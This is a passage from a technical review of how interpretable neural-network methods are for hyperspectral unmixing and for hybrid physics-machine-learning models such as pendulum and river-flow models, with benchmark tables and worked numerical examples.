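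But repeatable answers are not necessarily correct. Dabier and colleagues ran each of their methods ten times, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation of the abundance error across runs for four of those methods. The error is the total squared error divided by the sum of the squared reference abundances, so a method that returned zero for every abundance would score 1.

| Method | Jasper Ridge | Urban |
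|---|---|---|
| SiVM + FCLS (no neural network) | 0.187 ± 0 | 1.293 ± 0 |
| CNNAEU | 0.328 ± 0.16 | 0.712 ± 0.24 |
| UNMamba | 0.033 ± 0.04 | 0.215 ± 0.13 |
| nnAEU | 0.032 ± 0.01 | 0.149 ± 0.03 |

On Urban, the method without a neural network gave the same error every time, and that error was larger than answering zero would have given. On Jasper Ridge, UNMamba and nnAEU had almost the same average error, but UNMamba's varied about four times as much, so training it only once is riskier. These figures may understate the disagreement between runs, because two runs can have equal errors and still put the materials in different places.

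### The same problem outside optics

Researchers train many autoencoders hoping that each entry of the code will represent one real factor, such as the size or colour of an object. They call a code disentangled if changing one factor changes only one entry. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee such a code from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

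The proof by Locatello and colleagues has the same structure as the substitution with T, except that the re-mixing need not be linear. Suppose that in a set of images, the size and brightness of a disc vary independently and follow the same bell curve in standardised units. Define two new factors, (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2. These are also independent, follow the same bell curve, and together determine the image equally well, but a change in size alone changes both of them. Training a network on the images alone gives no basis for choosing one pair of factors over the other. Locatello and colleagues show that any set of two or more independent factors has infinitely many such alternatives, in which every new factor depends on every old one.

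The theorem does not apply directly to abundances because they are not independent. More soil, for example, leaves less room for vegetation. In the longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the researchers expect a similar result for dependent factors.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how disentangled the codes were, and the method together with the strength of its main setting explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, which determines a run's starting weights and other random choices. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels, and measures such as how well a network rebuilt its inputs did not help much.

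The theorem still allows the right factors to be recovered when the data have helpful structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that some models may naturally recover them in practice. Labels can supply the missing information, and so can knowing which images share a factor. Locatello and colleagues also cite proofs that the factors can be recovered using the order of observations in time. If the mixing is linear and the factors are independent, they can be recovered as long as they do not follow bell curves.

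Later work has found more sufficient assumptions for mixtures like those in unmixing. Barbarino and colleagues' result covers noisy data, and *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves that an alternative rule, which spreads the abundances as widely as possible, also gives a unique answer for sufficiently scattered pixels without noise. Both results combine an assumption about the model (the rule) with one about the data (the scattering). The two-material scene shows why both are necessary, because the minimum-volume rule gives a unique but wrong answer there.

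### What "by construction" guarantees

The linear mixing model is interpretable by construction in the sense that its answers are always spectra and fractions. An answer can have this form and still be wrong, such as 67% vegetation when the correct fraction is 60%. In blind unmixing, the answer is unique only under further assumptions, and whether they hold depends on the scene and cannot be determined from the equation alone.

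Principal component analysis, by contrast, gives components that are unique apart from their signs, as long as no two directions have equal variance, but that do not represent materials. Fu and colleagues tie interpretability to identifiability, arguing that if certain spectra and fractions produced the data, explaining the data means recovering them. By that standard, the analyst with the false endmembers can read her model, but it does not explain her scene.

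## What stays readable when a neural network does the unmixing?

The analyst with the false endmembers misread her scene, but she could explain every fraction she reported, because she chose the fractions that brought the predicted spectrum closest to the measured one. A neural network's fractions may have no such explanation. An unmixing method can have a readable output, forward model, or inference procedure, and a network can have one of these without the others. The output is readable if it consists of named quantities, such as 60% vegetation. The forward model, which goes from the materials to the spectrum, is readable if a person can follow how the fractions and endmembers produce the predicted spectrum. The inference procedure, which goes from the spectrum back to the fractions, is readable if a person can follow why the method chose 60% and not 50%.

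Fully constrained least squares is readable in all three ways. Once the analyst has written down the forward model, the inference follows, because the answer is the permitted mixture whose spectrum is closest to the pixel's.

### Autoencoders with a linear decoder

In the simplest unmixing networks, the code holds the abundances and the weights of a linear decoder are the endmembers. Chen and colleagues point out that the decoder alone determines the network's mixing model. They treat the encoder as a prior, a built-in preference for some abundance maps over others.

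A small example from 2026 is nnAEU ("Not New Autoencoder Unmixing"), by Dabier and colleagues. Its encoder ends in a softmax, a function that raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. The outputs are always positive and add up to one, so they would look like abundances even if the scores were meaningless.

The training loss has to connect these numbers to materials. In nnAEU it has four terms. The first two measure how far the predicted spectra are from the measured ones, in shape and in overall size. The third is lower when pixels are purer, and the fourth is lower when the endmembers are closer to the scene's average spectrum. The last two matter most when several splits fit equally well, and they can lead to the wrong one. In the earlier scene without pure pixels, the false endmembers lie closer to the average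 than the true ones and make every pixel look at least as pure as the true ones do, so both terms favour the false pair.

A linear decoder gives the user a way to check the encoder's output. Suppose the decoder holds the correct spectra for vegetation and soil, and the encoder returns 50% vegetation for the earlier pixel of (0.11, 0.42, 0.34). The decoder then predicts (0.125, 0.40, 0.35), which is 0.02 too low in the near-infrared band. Least squares with the same two endmembers gives 60% vegetation. The user can see that the encoder is ten percentage points away from the best fit under the network's own forward model, but not why. The encoder may have smoothed the pixel towards its neighbours, or training may have stopped too soon.

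### How much does the opaque part contribute?

Dabier and colleagues compared nnAEU with eight other networks and one classical method, training each ten times. The classical method, SiVM + FCLS, picks endmembers from the pixels by looking for the largest simplex, then applies fully constrained least squares. The table gives results for Samson and for Apex, a scene with 285 bands and four endmembers. Abundance error is measured as in the previous section's table, so returning zero everywhere would score 1.

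| Method | Weights (Apex) | Abundance error, Samson | Abundance error, Apex | Endmember angle, Apex (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiVM + FCLS | 0 | 0.438 ± 0 | 0.943 ± 0 | 0.244 ± 0 |
| UnDIP | 1.9 million | 0.453 ± 0 | 1.003 ± 0 | 0.244 ± 0 |
| CNNAEU | 261,000 | 0.112 ± 0.11 | 0.263 ± 0.12 | 0.362 ± 0.24 |
| SSST-GAN | 175 million | 0.078 ± 0.03 | 0.808 ± 0.03 | 0.380 ± 0.09 |
| A2SAN | 56,000 | 0.014 ± 0 | 0.117 ± 0.01 | 0.080 ± 0.01 |
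| UNMamba | 260,000 | 0.014 ± 0 | 0.116 ± 0.05 | 0.139 ± 0.06 |
| nnAEU | 22,000 | 0.015 ± 0 | 0.127 ± 0.01 | 0.064 ± 0 |

The best networks beat the classical method by a wide margin, but UnDIP did not. It finds its endmembers by geometric search and uses a network only for the abundances. Its endmember errors were identical to those of SiVM, and its abundance errors were close to the classical ones on all four test scenes. Replacing least squares with a network of 1.9 million weights therefore made little difference when the endmembers stayed the same. This suggests that the other networks gain much of their accuracy by finding better endmembers, which are the part a user can read.

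That conclusion is tentative. On Apex, CNNAEU had worse endmember angles than SiVM but much better abundances. Dabier and colleagues could not reproduce the published performance of UnDIP or of four of the other networks. For Samson, Jasper Ridge and Urban, the reference abundances came from linear unmixing, which favors any method that finds the same endmembers as the analyst who made those references.

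nnAEU began as an attempt to find out which parts of UNMamba, a leading network from 2025, were doing the work. UNMamba contains three blocks meant to capture relationships between distant pixels and between bands. Dabier and colleagues removed the blocks and retrained what was left. On Jasper Ridge the abundance error fell from 0.033 to 0.019, and on Urban it hardly changed, at 0.217 against 0.215, although the network had shrunk from 3.8 million weights to 69,000. Someone who explained UNMamba's abundances by describing those blocks might have described the trained network accurately, but the task did not require them. The researchers caution that such components may still be useful with more data, since these networks learn from a single image.

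Foundation models, which are large networks trained on many unlabelled images and then reused for other tasks, go in the opposite direction. In their benchmark, Dabier and colleagues froze such a model, passed its features to a small autoencoder with a linear decoder, and found that this can match the best specialised networks. The forward model is as readable as nnAEU's, but the inference is harder to follow because most of these models compute one set of features for a whole patch of pixels. The best-performing version recovers features for each pixel by taking a weighted sum over all the patches in the scene. This step uses the 9.8 million weights mentioned earlier, or 196 for each of the 50,176 pixels in the resized image. As a result, the abundance estimated in one corner of the scene can depend on what lies in another.

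The researchers also average the endmembers and abundances from 15 training runs, which improves accuracy and reduces the variation between repeats. But the averages are less faithful to the individual networks. Suppose one run gives vegetation a near-infrared reflectance of 0.50 and an abundance of 60%, and another gives it 0.30 and 100%. In both runs, vegetation contributes 0.30 to the pixel's reflectance. The averages, 0.40 and 80%, give a contribution of 0.32, which neither network computed.

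### Turning an algorithm into layers

Unrolling tries to make the inference readable as well. It starts with an algorithm that improves a guess in small steps, turns each step into a network layer, and learns some of the numbers in the step from data. One such algorithm, iterative shrinkage-thresholding, updates the abundances a by the rule

a ← max(0, a − ηEᵀ(Ea − y) − ηs)

Ea − y is the gap between the predicted and measured spectra. Multiplying it by Eᵀ shows how the misfit changes with each abundance. η is the step size, and s is a small penalty that shrinks every abundance, so materials with little support drop to zero.

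For the example pixel, a first guess of 50% vegetation and 50% soil leaves a gap of (0.015, −0.020, 0.010). Multiplying the gap by the vegetation spectrum in each band and summing the results gives −0.00625. The same calculation for soil gives 0.001. With a step size of 2, vegetation rises to 51.25% and soil falls to 49.8%. A penalty of 0.001 would then take 0.2 points off each. Without the penalty, both abundances are within one point of 60% and 40% after 33 rounds.

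A network with 33 of these layers and no learned parameters would be the algorithm itself. *Learning Interpretable Deep Disentangled Neural Networks for Hyperspectral Unmixing* uses ten such hidden layers in one part of its network, ID-Net. This part starts from the unconstrained least-squares answer and keeps the endmember table E in every layer. Training sets only the step sizes, the penalty and a final scaling factor, about a dozen numbers. A user can stop at any layer, read the provisional abundances, and see which mismatch in the spectrum caused the next change.

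Other unrolled networks learn much more. Chen and colleagues describe one based on an algorithm called ADMM, in which each step begins with

a = Wy + B(z + v)

where z and v carry corrections over from the previous step. In the original algorithm, W and B follow from the endmembers. If we leave out a small damping term, the vegetation row of W in the three-band example is (−1.98, 2.92, −1.19). Near-infrared light counts towards vegetation, and red and shortwave infrared light count against it. Applied to the pixel, the row gives 0.60.

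The network version learns every entry of W and B freely, and separately for each layer. For an image with 156 bands and three materials, that is 477 numbers per layer. The layers still look like steps of ADMM, but W and B no longer have to be consistent with each other or with any single set of spectra. If a geologist corrects an error in the soil endmember, the original algorithm's abundances change, but the learned matrices do not. This freedom can improve accuracy when the endmembers are slightly wrong, but training such a network usually requires examples with known abundances, which few scenes have.

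### Networks that learn from pure pixels

In EGU-Net, the "endmember-guided unmixing network", examples give the outputs their meaning. Methods of this type first extract pixels that seem to contain only one material, then train the network to assign that material an abundance of 100%. Chen and colleagues describe a similar two-stream design, in which one encoder learns from the endmembers and transfers what it has learned to a parallel encoder that estimates the abundances.

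This gives each entry of the code a name, because the entry that responds to the soil examples is the soil entry. It does not make the encoder's calculation easier to follow, and the names are only as accurate as the examples. If the purest vegetation pixel in a scene is only 80% vegetation, the network learns to label 80% vegetation as 100%. The examples also cover only the extremes, and on Samson, EGU-Net identified most pixels in the vegetation and soil maps as completely pure.

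ID-Net also trains on supposedly pure pixels, 100 for each material, but it adds explicit parts for the two effects that the linear model leaves out. Its forward model is

y = Ea + g(a, E) + n

where E can differ from pixel to pixel and g is a neural network that accounts for nonlinear mixing. The parts vary a good deal in how readable they are.

The network outputs the abundances as a Dirichlet distribution, which covers only fractions that are non-negative and add up to one. Parameters of 6 and 4, for example, mean 60% vegetation and 40% soil with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, while 60 and 40 give the same fractions with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Each estimate therefore comes with an uncertainty, but the experiments test only the abundances, not whether the uncertainties are the right size.

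For each endmember, ID-Net computes two numbers per pixel, and another network turns them into a spectrum. The user can compare that spectrum with a spectral library. The two numbers are unlabeled and could stand for moisture, slope or a combination of both.

The nonlinear part, g, has no assumed physical form. It covers whatever the linear part leaves over, and a penalty on its weights keeps it small. The inference is similar, with the readable unrolled layers running alongside an ordinary neural network. For Samson, that network has more than 76,000 weights, compared with a dozen in the unrolled layers. The researchers chose the penalty strengths by hand from a range of 0.0001 to 100,000, and this choice affects how much of a pixel's spectrum the method attributes to nonlinear mixing. They acknowledge that nonlinearity and endmember variability jointly affect the results and that separating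 them "is not trivial".

The paper tested ID-Net on two artificial scenes with known abundances. One added two-bounce light to a linear mixture, and the other varied the materials' spectra from pixel to pixel. The errors below are relative root-mean-square errors, so they can't be compared with those in the previous table.

| Method | Two-bounce light | Varying spectra |
|---|---|---|
| Fully constrained least squares | 0.371 | 0.511 |
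| ELMM (no neural network) | 0.236 | 0.439 |
| NDU (no neural network) | 0.277 | 0.516 |
| DeepGUn | 0.246 | 0.240 |
| EGU-Net | 0.313 | 0.758 |
| RBF-AEC (autoencoder) | 0.458 | 0.514 |
| ID-Net | 0.170 | 0.191 |

ID-Net was the most accurate method on both scenes. But on the first scene, ELMM, a linear model with adjustable brightness factors, beat all three neural network methods other than ID-Net, and on the second, ordinary least squares beat EGU-Net and RBF-AEC. NDU reproduced the spectra of the second scene with a relative error of only 0.0001 but still got the abundances badly wrong. The paper reports one figure for each method and no spread across runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

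### Nonlinear physics in the loss and the decoder

When the materials form a fine powder, a linear decoder models the wrong physics. *HapkeCNN*, by Rasti, Koirala and Scheunders, addresses this by putting Hapke's model into the training loss. The network's last layer holds the endmember reflectances, and the layer before it gives the abundances. The loss converts the endmembers to albedos, mixes them linearly, converts the mixture back to reflectance and compares it with the image.

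The network never performs this calculation. Its last layer multiplies reflectances by abundances, so its direct output is a linear mixture, and a second term in the loss also penalizes differences between that output and the image. These two requirements conflict whenever Hapke's model and the linear model disagree. Rasti and colleagues gave the second term a weight of only 0.0001, and found that errors rose considerably at 0.001 or more. Users have to look at the loss to find out what the abundances mean, because reading the last layer as the forward model would give them the wrong physics.

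The network's input is random noise. Training adjusts the weights for 8,000 rounds until the network turns this noise into abundances and endmembers that reproduce the image. The network therefore has no rule that takes in a pixel's spectrum and returns its abundances. If it reports 30% soil, the explanation is the whole course of training, and the usual question of which bands led to that figure doesn't apply.

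HapkeCNN was accurate in its developers' tests. In a simulated scene with pure pixels and a signal 10,000 times as powerful as the noise, its typical abundance error over ten runs was 0.80 ± 0.03 percentage points. NMF-QMV, which doesn't use a neural network, had an error of 1.26 ± 0.11 points after the researchers converted the data to albedos. With a tenth of the noise, least squares on the albedos had the lowest error, 0.29 ± 0.08 points, compared with 0.63 ± 0.02 for HapkeCNN. On an image assembled from laboratory spectra of mineral mixtures, HapkeCNN's error was 1.6 points and NMF-QMV's was 6.7.

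But Hapke's model generated the simulated scenes, and Rasti and colleagues say they chose the laboratory spectra because the model fits them well. These tests show that the network can recover the abundances when the physics in its loss is right. The building-material powders described earlier are a harder case, because Hapke's equation did little better on them than guessing equal shares.

Tao, Koirala and colleagues, in *MPGU-Net*, put nonlinear equations into the decoder itself. If x is the linear mixture in one band, their two versions predict

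x + px² or (1 − p)x / (1 − px)

The first is the post-nonlinear model. The second is the multilinear model, which allows light to bounce many times. The forward model is explicit, and one number per pixel, p, sets the strength of the nonlinear effect.

The value of p is hard to interpret. In the multilinear model, p is supposed to be the probability that light interacts with another material, but the network can return anything from −0.5 to 0.5, and a probability cannot be negative. The two versions also use p in opposite ways. When x is 0.42 and p is 0.3, the first predicts a brighter pixel, at 0.47, and the second a darker one, at 0.34.

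The network computes p from the linear mixture it has already reconstructed, without using the measured spectrum again. Two pixels with the same estimated abundances therefore get the same p, even if light bounces more in one of them because its trees are taller. A map of p can show only scattering that varies with the estimated composition, though it may look like a map of scattering in general.

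Both groups tested their networks on a computer-generated citrus orchard of soil, weeds and trees, where the true abundances are known. Tao and colleagues average the errors of the three materials slightly differently, so the table gives their figures converted to the measure Rasti and colleagues use. The table also includes uDAS, an autoencoder with a linear decoder that Tao and colleagues ran for comparison.

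| Method | Mixing model | Abundance error (percentage points) | Endmember angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HapkeCNN | Closely mixed grains | 13.1 | 10.4 |
| MPGU-Net | Post-nonlinear | 13.7 | 5.2 |
| MPGU-Net | Multilinear | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| uDAS | Linear | 14.2 | 8.1 |

Four networks built on incompatible models of light reached nearly the same accuracy. The blind methods without neural networks did much worse, with errors of about 25 points or more, so the networks were clearly useful. But their success is no evidence that the physics in any one of them is right. Hapke's model describes powders, so an orchard is an unusual place to apply it, and Rasti and colleagues say they chose the scene mainly because the model performs well on it. Of the four networks, theirs estimated abundances most accurately and endmembers least accurately. They attribute this to differences in brightness, which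 affect abundances but not the angle between two spectra.

### A decoder with nothing to learn

*Physics-Informed Spectral Modeling for Hyperspectral Imaging* (Gawrysiak, 2025) presents PhISM, an autoencoder with the most readable forward model among these networks, although that model contains no materials. PhISM's decoder has no trainable weights and adds five or ten smooth, lopsided bell curves to the average spectrum. The latent code contains each curve's position, width, skew and height, so anyone can plot the curves and see how they produce the spectrum.

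The curves do not represent amounts of anything on the ground, and their heights can be negative, like scores in principal component analysis. Gawrysiak chose this family of curves because it did best in preliminary experiments, and aimed for physical plausibility more than a faithful model of the light. The encoder is an ordinary network of 1.2 million weights, so the reason for a curve's position remains hidden.

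In one variant of PhISM, all pixels share a common set of parts. Training fixes the shapes of the curves for the whole dataset, and only their heights change from pixel to pixel, much as abundances do in unmixing. This makes pixels easier to compare because each curve has the same shape everywhere, but the variant was less accurate than the full version on all five benchmarks. On Indian Pines, a farming and forest scene, a classifier that used the fixed curves reached an average accuracy of 48.8% ± 0.9 across the land-cover classes, compared with 54.6% ± 0.8 for the full version and 50.4% ± 0.8 for an ordinary autoencoder. None of the benchmarks involved estimating abundances, so the size of the loss in unmixing could be different.

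### Testing the word "interpretable"

The designs differ most in the last column of this table, although researchers may call any of them interpretable.

| Design | Is the output readable? | Is the forward model readable? | Is the inference readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with a linear decoder | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unrolled layers that keep the endmembers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unrolled layers with free matrices | Yes | Yes | Only the sequence of steps |
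| EGU-Net | Yes | Depends on the decoder | No |
| ID-Net | Yes, apart from two numbers per endmember | The linear part | The unrolled part |
| HapkeCNN | Yes | Yes, but it is in the loss | No |
| MPGU-Net | Yes, apart from p | Yes | No |
| PhISM | Yes, as curves and not materials | Yes | No |

The case for calling these models interpretable rests mostly on their design. The ID-Net paper points to its separate parts and independence assumptions. Tao and colleagues credit MPGU-Net with "strong physical interpretability" because its mixing equations are explicit. Gawrysiak plots the curves for three randomly chosen pixels, observes that they run in order from green to infrared, and expects the same of other pixels in the same classes. These are reasons to expect that a person could understand part of the model, but they do not show whether anyone does, or how much of the network's behaviour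 that part accounts for.

Researchers could measure some of this without recruiting participants. For a network with a linear decoder, they could recompute the abundances from its endmembers by least squares and report the average difference from the encoder's abundances. If the difference were close to zero, users could replace the encoder with a procedure they can follow. A large difference would show how much of the result the readable part leaves unexplained. It would not prove the encoder wrong, since the encoder might be reducing noise by combining neighbouring pixels.

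To test whether people understand the network, we would need an experiment like the one with the New York apartments. Specialists could study the endmembers and a few worked pixels, then predict the network's abundances for new ones. The new pixels should include some that the network gets wrong, because in the apartment study, people who could see the model's weights were worse at correcting its largest error.

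## Can the learned part of a hybrid model override the physics?

Without the penalty on its nonlinear part, ID-Net could reproduce most of a spectrum with that part alone, and the abundances could take almost any values without making the fit worse. A similar problem can arise in other hybrid models, which combine physics equations with components learned from data. Most of the evidence comes from studies of pendulums, waves and rivers, where researchers know the true parameters or have long records to test against.

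### Where the learning happens

What a user can read in a hybrid model depends largely on which part of it comes from training.

| Role of the network | What a user can read | What still needs post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the parameters of a physical equation | The equation, its internal quantities and the parameter values | Why the network chose those values, and whether the internal quantities still deserve their names |
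| Adds a correction to the equation | The equation, its parameters and the size of the correction | What the correction represents |
| Replaces one process | The other processes, and what goes into and out of the learned one | The relationship inside the learned process |
| Learns under a physical penalty | The penalty, and any physical parameters fitted along with the network | The network, and how closely it obeys the penalty |
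| Imitates a simulator | The original simulator | The imitation, and where it departs from the original |

In the first design, for example, a river model has a rule for how fast water drains from the soil, and a network can pick a new drainage rate every day based on recent weather. The third design keeps the rate fixed but replaces one of the model's rules with a network. *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) cites river models by Li and colleagues that embed small networks in this way. If such a network calculates evaporation from temperature alone, one graph shows everything it does, but explaining a network with 20 inputs requires post-hoc methods.

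A physical penalty is a term in the training loss that grows when the outputs violate an equation, as in HapkeCNN. The finished network does not have to contain the equation. Takeishi and Kalousis (2021), in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*, point out that the penalty is not well defined unless the physics is fairly complete. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, tried a method of this type on a simulated pendulum. When the equation left out friction, the estimated period was off by 22.1%, compared with 13.2% when they fitted the same equation without a network. When the equation included friction, the average error over both parameters was 7.1% with the network and 0.45% without it.

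Networks that imitate a simulator, called surrogates, exist mainly to save computing time. Gambhir and colleagues argue that researchers do not need to understand a surrogate's inner workings in much detail as long as it reproduces the simulator accurately. Its scientific meaning comes from the simulator, but researchers still have to test it under extreme conditions to find where it stops being reliable. A surrogate contains no physics that a network could override. The risk of a network overriding the physics is greatest in the first two designs, where an equation and a flexible network fit the same data together.

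### Why almost any parameter can fit

A hybrid with a correction has the form

y = physics(x, θ) + network(x)

where θ is a physical parameter. Suppose a pendulum making small swings obeys

acceleration = −4 × angle − 0.5 × speed

The second term is friction. A physicist who models gravity but forgets friction writes the physical part as −θ × angle and lets a network learn the rest. If θ is 4, the network has to learn −0.5 × speed. If θ is 10, the network can learn 6 × angle − 0.5 × speed, and the total is the same. At an angle of 0.2 and a speed of 0.4, the physical part and the network contribute −0.8 and −0.2 when θ is 4, and −2.0 and 1.0 when θ is 10. Both pairs sum to −1.0.

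Every value of θ therefore fits perfectly, so θ is not identifiable, just as the endmembers in blind unmixing are not identifiable without further assumptions. Training will still return some value, which the physicist may report as a measurement of the pendulum.

### Keeping the correction small

Yin and colleagues' remedy, APHYNITY, chooses the smallest correction that lets the model reproduce the data. They measure the correction's size by averaging its square over the recorded states. Exact agreement is difficult to enforce, so they minimise the size of the correction plus a multiple of the forecasting error, and raise the multiple during training.

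This problem provably has exactly one best answer under a mild condition. With the paper's measure of size, it is enough that the equations the physicist allows form a closed, convex set, meaning that the set includes its boundary and any weighted average of two allowed equations is also allowed. The pendulum equations with θ at or above some minimum meet this condition.

A unique answer can still be wrong. If the recordings include equally many states with speeds of 0.4 and −0.4 at each angle, the smallest correction gives the correct θ of 4. But suppose the recordings cover only the pendulum's return to the centre, when its speed is −2 times its angle. Friction then adds exactly 1 × angle to the acceleration, so θ = 3 explains the data with no correction. The method attributes to the equation any effect the equation can reproduce, including some caused by the missing physics.

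The tests used simulated data, so the true parameters were known. The three systems were a pair of chemicals that spread out and react with each other, a wave that gradually dies down, and a pendulum with friction. The table gives the percentage error in the physical parameters.

| System | Equation alone | With an unrestrained network | With the smallest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, reaction left out | 67.6 | 8.4 | 2.3 |
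| Chemicals, complete equation | 0.17 | 25.4 | 0.096 |
| Wave, damping left out | 10.4 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Wave, complete equation | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Pendulum, friction left out | 13.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Pendulum, complete equation | 0.45 | 4.65 | 0.39 |

The second row shows the clearest case of override. The equation was already complete, but adding a network without restraining it raised the parameter error from 0.17% to 25.4%. This error was hard to detect from the forecasts, which were much more accurate than those of any model that left out the reaction, even though the best of those models had its parameters right to within 2.3%.

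Even an unrestrained network improved the parameter estimates in all three systems when the equation was incomplete, because fitting such an equation alone distorts its parameters to compensate for what is missing. For the wave and the incomplete pendulum, restraining the network's correction improved the estimates only slightly more.

A user can also take a large correction as a sign that the physics is incomplete, although she cannot tell from its size what is missing. For the pendulum, the correction's squared size was 132 when the equation left out friction and 8.5 when the equation included it.

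### Comparing the model with its physics-only version

Takeishi and Kalousis address the same problem in variational autoencoders, which can generate new examples and encode each input as a range of likely codes instead of a single one. In their design, one part of the code is meant to represent a physical quantity, such as a pendulum's natural frequency. A physical equation in the decoder uses this quantity, and a neural network models the effects the equation leaves out.

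Measuring the correction's size does not work if the network transforms the equation's output instead of adding to it. Takeishi and Kalousis therefore compare the full model with a physics-only version, in which a very simple function replaces the network, and penalise the difference between them. When the network only adds a correction and the noise is normally distributed, part of this penalty is the correction's squared size, which APHYNITY also penalises.

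Two more penalties tie the code to the physics. During training, the computer picks a frequency, simulates a swing with the equation alone, and trains the encoder to recover that frequency. Real recordings also include friction and outside forces, so the first stage of the encoder learns to turn a real recording into the cleaner one that the equation would have produced.

The method was tested on a pendulum with friction and a driving force, and on a substance that spreads along a line while drifting in one direction. The supplied equations left out the friction, driving force and drift. The table shows average errors over 20 training runs.

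| Model | Pendulum: recording | Pendulum: frequency | Drifting substance: recording | Drifting substance: rate of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 0.438 | none | 0.040 | none |
| Equation only | 1.55 | 0.232 | 0.393 | 0.010 |
| Both, without penalties | 0.370 | 1.04 | 0.040 | 0.258 |
| Both, with penalties | 0.363 | 0.229 | 0.044 | 0.010 |

The hybrids reproduced the recordings about equally well with and without the penalties. But without them, the error in the frequency was more than four times as large, and the error in the rate of spread was about 27 times as large. Comparing the models only by how well they rebuilt their inputs would therefore not have shown which one had a physically meaningful code.

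The penalised hybrid estimated the physical quantities about as well as the equation alone, but no better. The penalties kept the network from making the estimates worse, whereas in Yin and colleagues' tests a restrained network improved them. On the pendulum, the penalty based on comparison with the physics-only version had the largest effect. Removing only that penalty raised the frequency error to 0.889, while removing either of the others left it below 0.28.

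Another test used recordings of people's hip, knee and ankle angles as they walked. No specific equation was available, so the researchers used a general law of mechanics and trained a network to supply the energy function it requires. Without penalties, the law's output was almost meaningless, and a second network reproduced the walk almost by itself. With penalties, the law's output alone resembled the recording, and the average error fell slightly, from 0.273 to 0.259. But the energy function is itself a neural network with unnamed coordinates, so a user learns much less from it than from a pendulum's frequency, even when the model relies on it heavily.

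*Physics-informed Variational Autoencoders for Improved Robustness to Environmental Factors of Variation* (2022) classifies the pixels of airborne hyperspectral images with a related autoencoder that also balances physics and trainable parts.

### A good water model and an absurd one

The largest tests of whether the learned part can override the physics come from hydrology. Many forecasters predict a river's flow with conceptual models, which represent the land that drains into the river as a few connected "buckets". Rain fills the buckets, evaporation removes some of the water, and the rest flows out at rates that the modeller adjusts to match past measurements. These models are easy to interpret, but LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) usually predict flow more accurately. An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps in its internal state.

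Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, combined the two. Their LSTM took a year of daily weather and 22 facts about each river basin as input, and set new parameters for a water model each day. They trained it to match only river flow, using data from British rivers from 1980 to 1997, and tested it on 669 basins from 1998 to 2008.

They tried three water models. The first is sound and has five stores: one for snow, one for soil water, and three for water that reaches the river at different speeds. The second is a single bucket. The third is deliberately absurd. Rain first enters the slowest store, which normally represents groundwater, then a faster one, then the soil, and finally the river.

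The table gives the median efficiency across the basins. Efficiency is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average flow, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. The last column shows how closely soil moisture in each trained system followed reference data.

| Water model | Efficiency alone | Efficiency with the network | Soil moisture correlation |
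|---|---|---|---|
| None (pure network) | – | 0.87 | 0.90, using a probe |
| Sound model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Absurd model | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The network made up for nearly everything the single bucket lacked, and their hybrid was slightly more accurate than the one with the sound model. The absurd hybrid did better than the sound model alone in 60% of the basins. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues therefore warn against using the accuracy of such hybrids to decide which water model is best.

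This can happen through the bucket's own equation, without any added correction. Each day's outflow is the stored water divided by a number k. With k fixed at 50, a bucket holding 100 millimetres releases 2 millimetres that day, and the flow can change only as fast as the bucket fills or empties. But the network could set k anywhere from 1 to 500 each day, so the same 100 millimetres could produce anything from 0.2 to 100 millimetres of flow. The equation would then do little more than prevent water from leaving before it arrives.

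That remaining rule did have an effect. The pure network scored below zero in 3 basins, and the hybrid with the sound model in 44. In 37 of those 44, the sound model alone was also among the worst performers. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suspect errors in the weather data. A pure network can learn to correct for rainfall figures that are too low, but the hybrid must conserve water, so it cannot add what is missing.

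The researchers repeated the comparison on 60 basins with little human influence, where reservoirs and withdrawals should not put the water models at a disadvantage. The pure network scored 0.88, and the hybrids scored 0.87 with the sound model, 0.88 with the single bucket and 0.82 with the absurd model. The sound model alone scored 0.76, the same as before.

### Does correct soil moisture show that the physics survived?

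Supporters of hybrids often point to quantities that the model gets right without training on them. The soil store in the sound hybrid had a median correlation of 0.86 with soil moisture from ERA5-Land, although the network had never received soil moisture data. This seems to be good evidence that the store still represented soil.

The absurd hybrid weakens that argument, because its correlation was almost the same, at 0.85. Rain and evaporation largely determine how wet the soil is, and every water model receives both as inputs. A store that fills in wet weather and empties in dry weather will follow soil moisture fairly well wherever it sits in the model. The sound model also reached 0.86 without a network, so the network did not improve the correlation.

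The reference data also have limits. ERA5-Land is a reanalysis, so its soil moisture values come from a computer model's reconstruction rather than measurements at each site. It covers four depths, and the researchers reported results for the one that matched best in all cases, between 28 and 100 centimetres.

A network with no physics component can also yield soil moisture estimates. Lees and colleagues trained a probe, a small model that reads a chosen quantity from a network's internal state, on an LSTM that predicts flow in the same rivers. The probe's estimates had a median correlation of 0.90 with ERA5-Land, higher than any hybrid's, and most of this advantage came from basins where the hybrid did badly. The comparison is not quite equal, because the probe was trained on soil moisture data and the hybrid was not. But a simple linear probe needs few examples, so Acuña Espinoza and colleagues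 consider the hybrid's advantage of not needing such data small in many cases.

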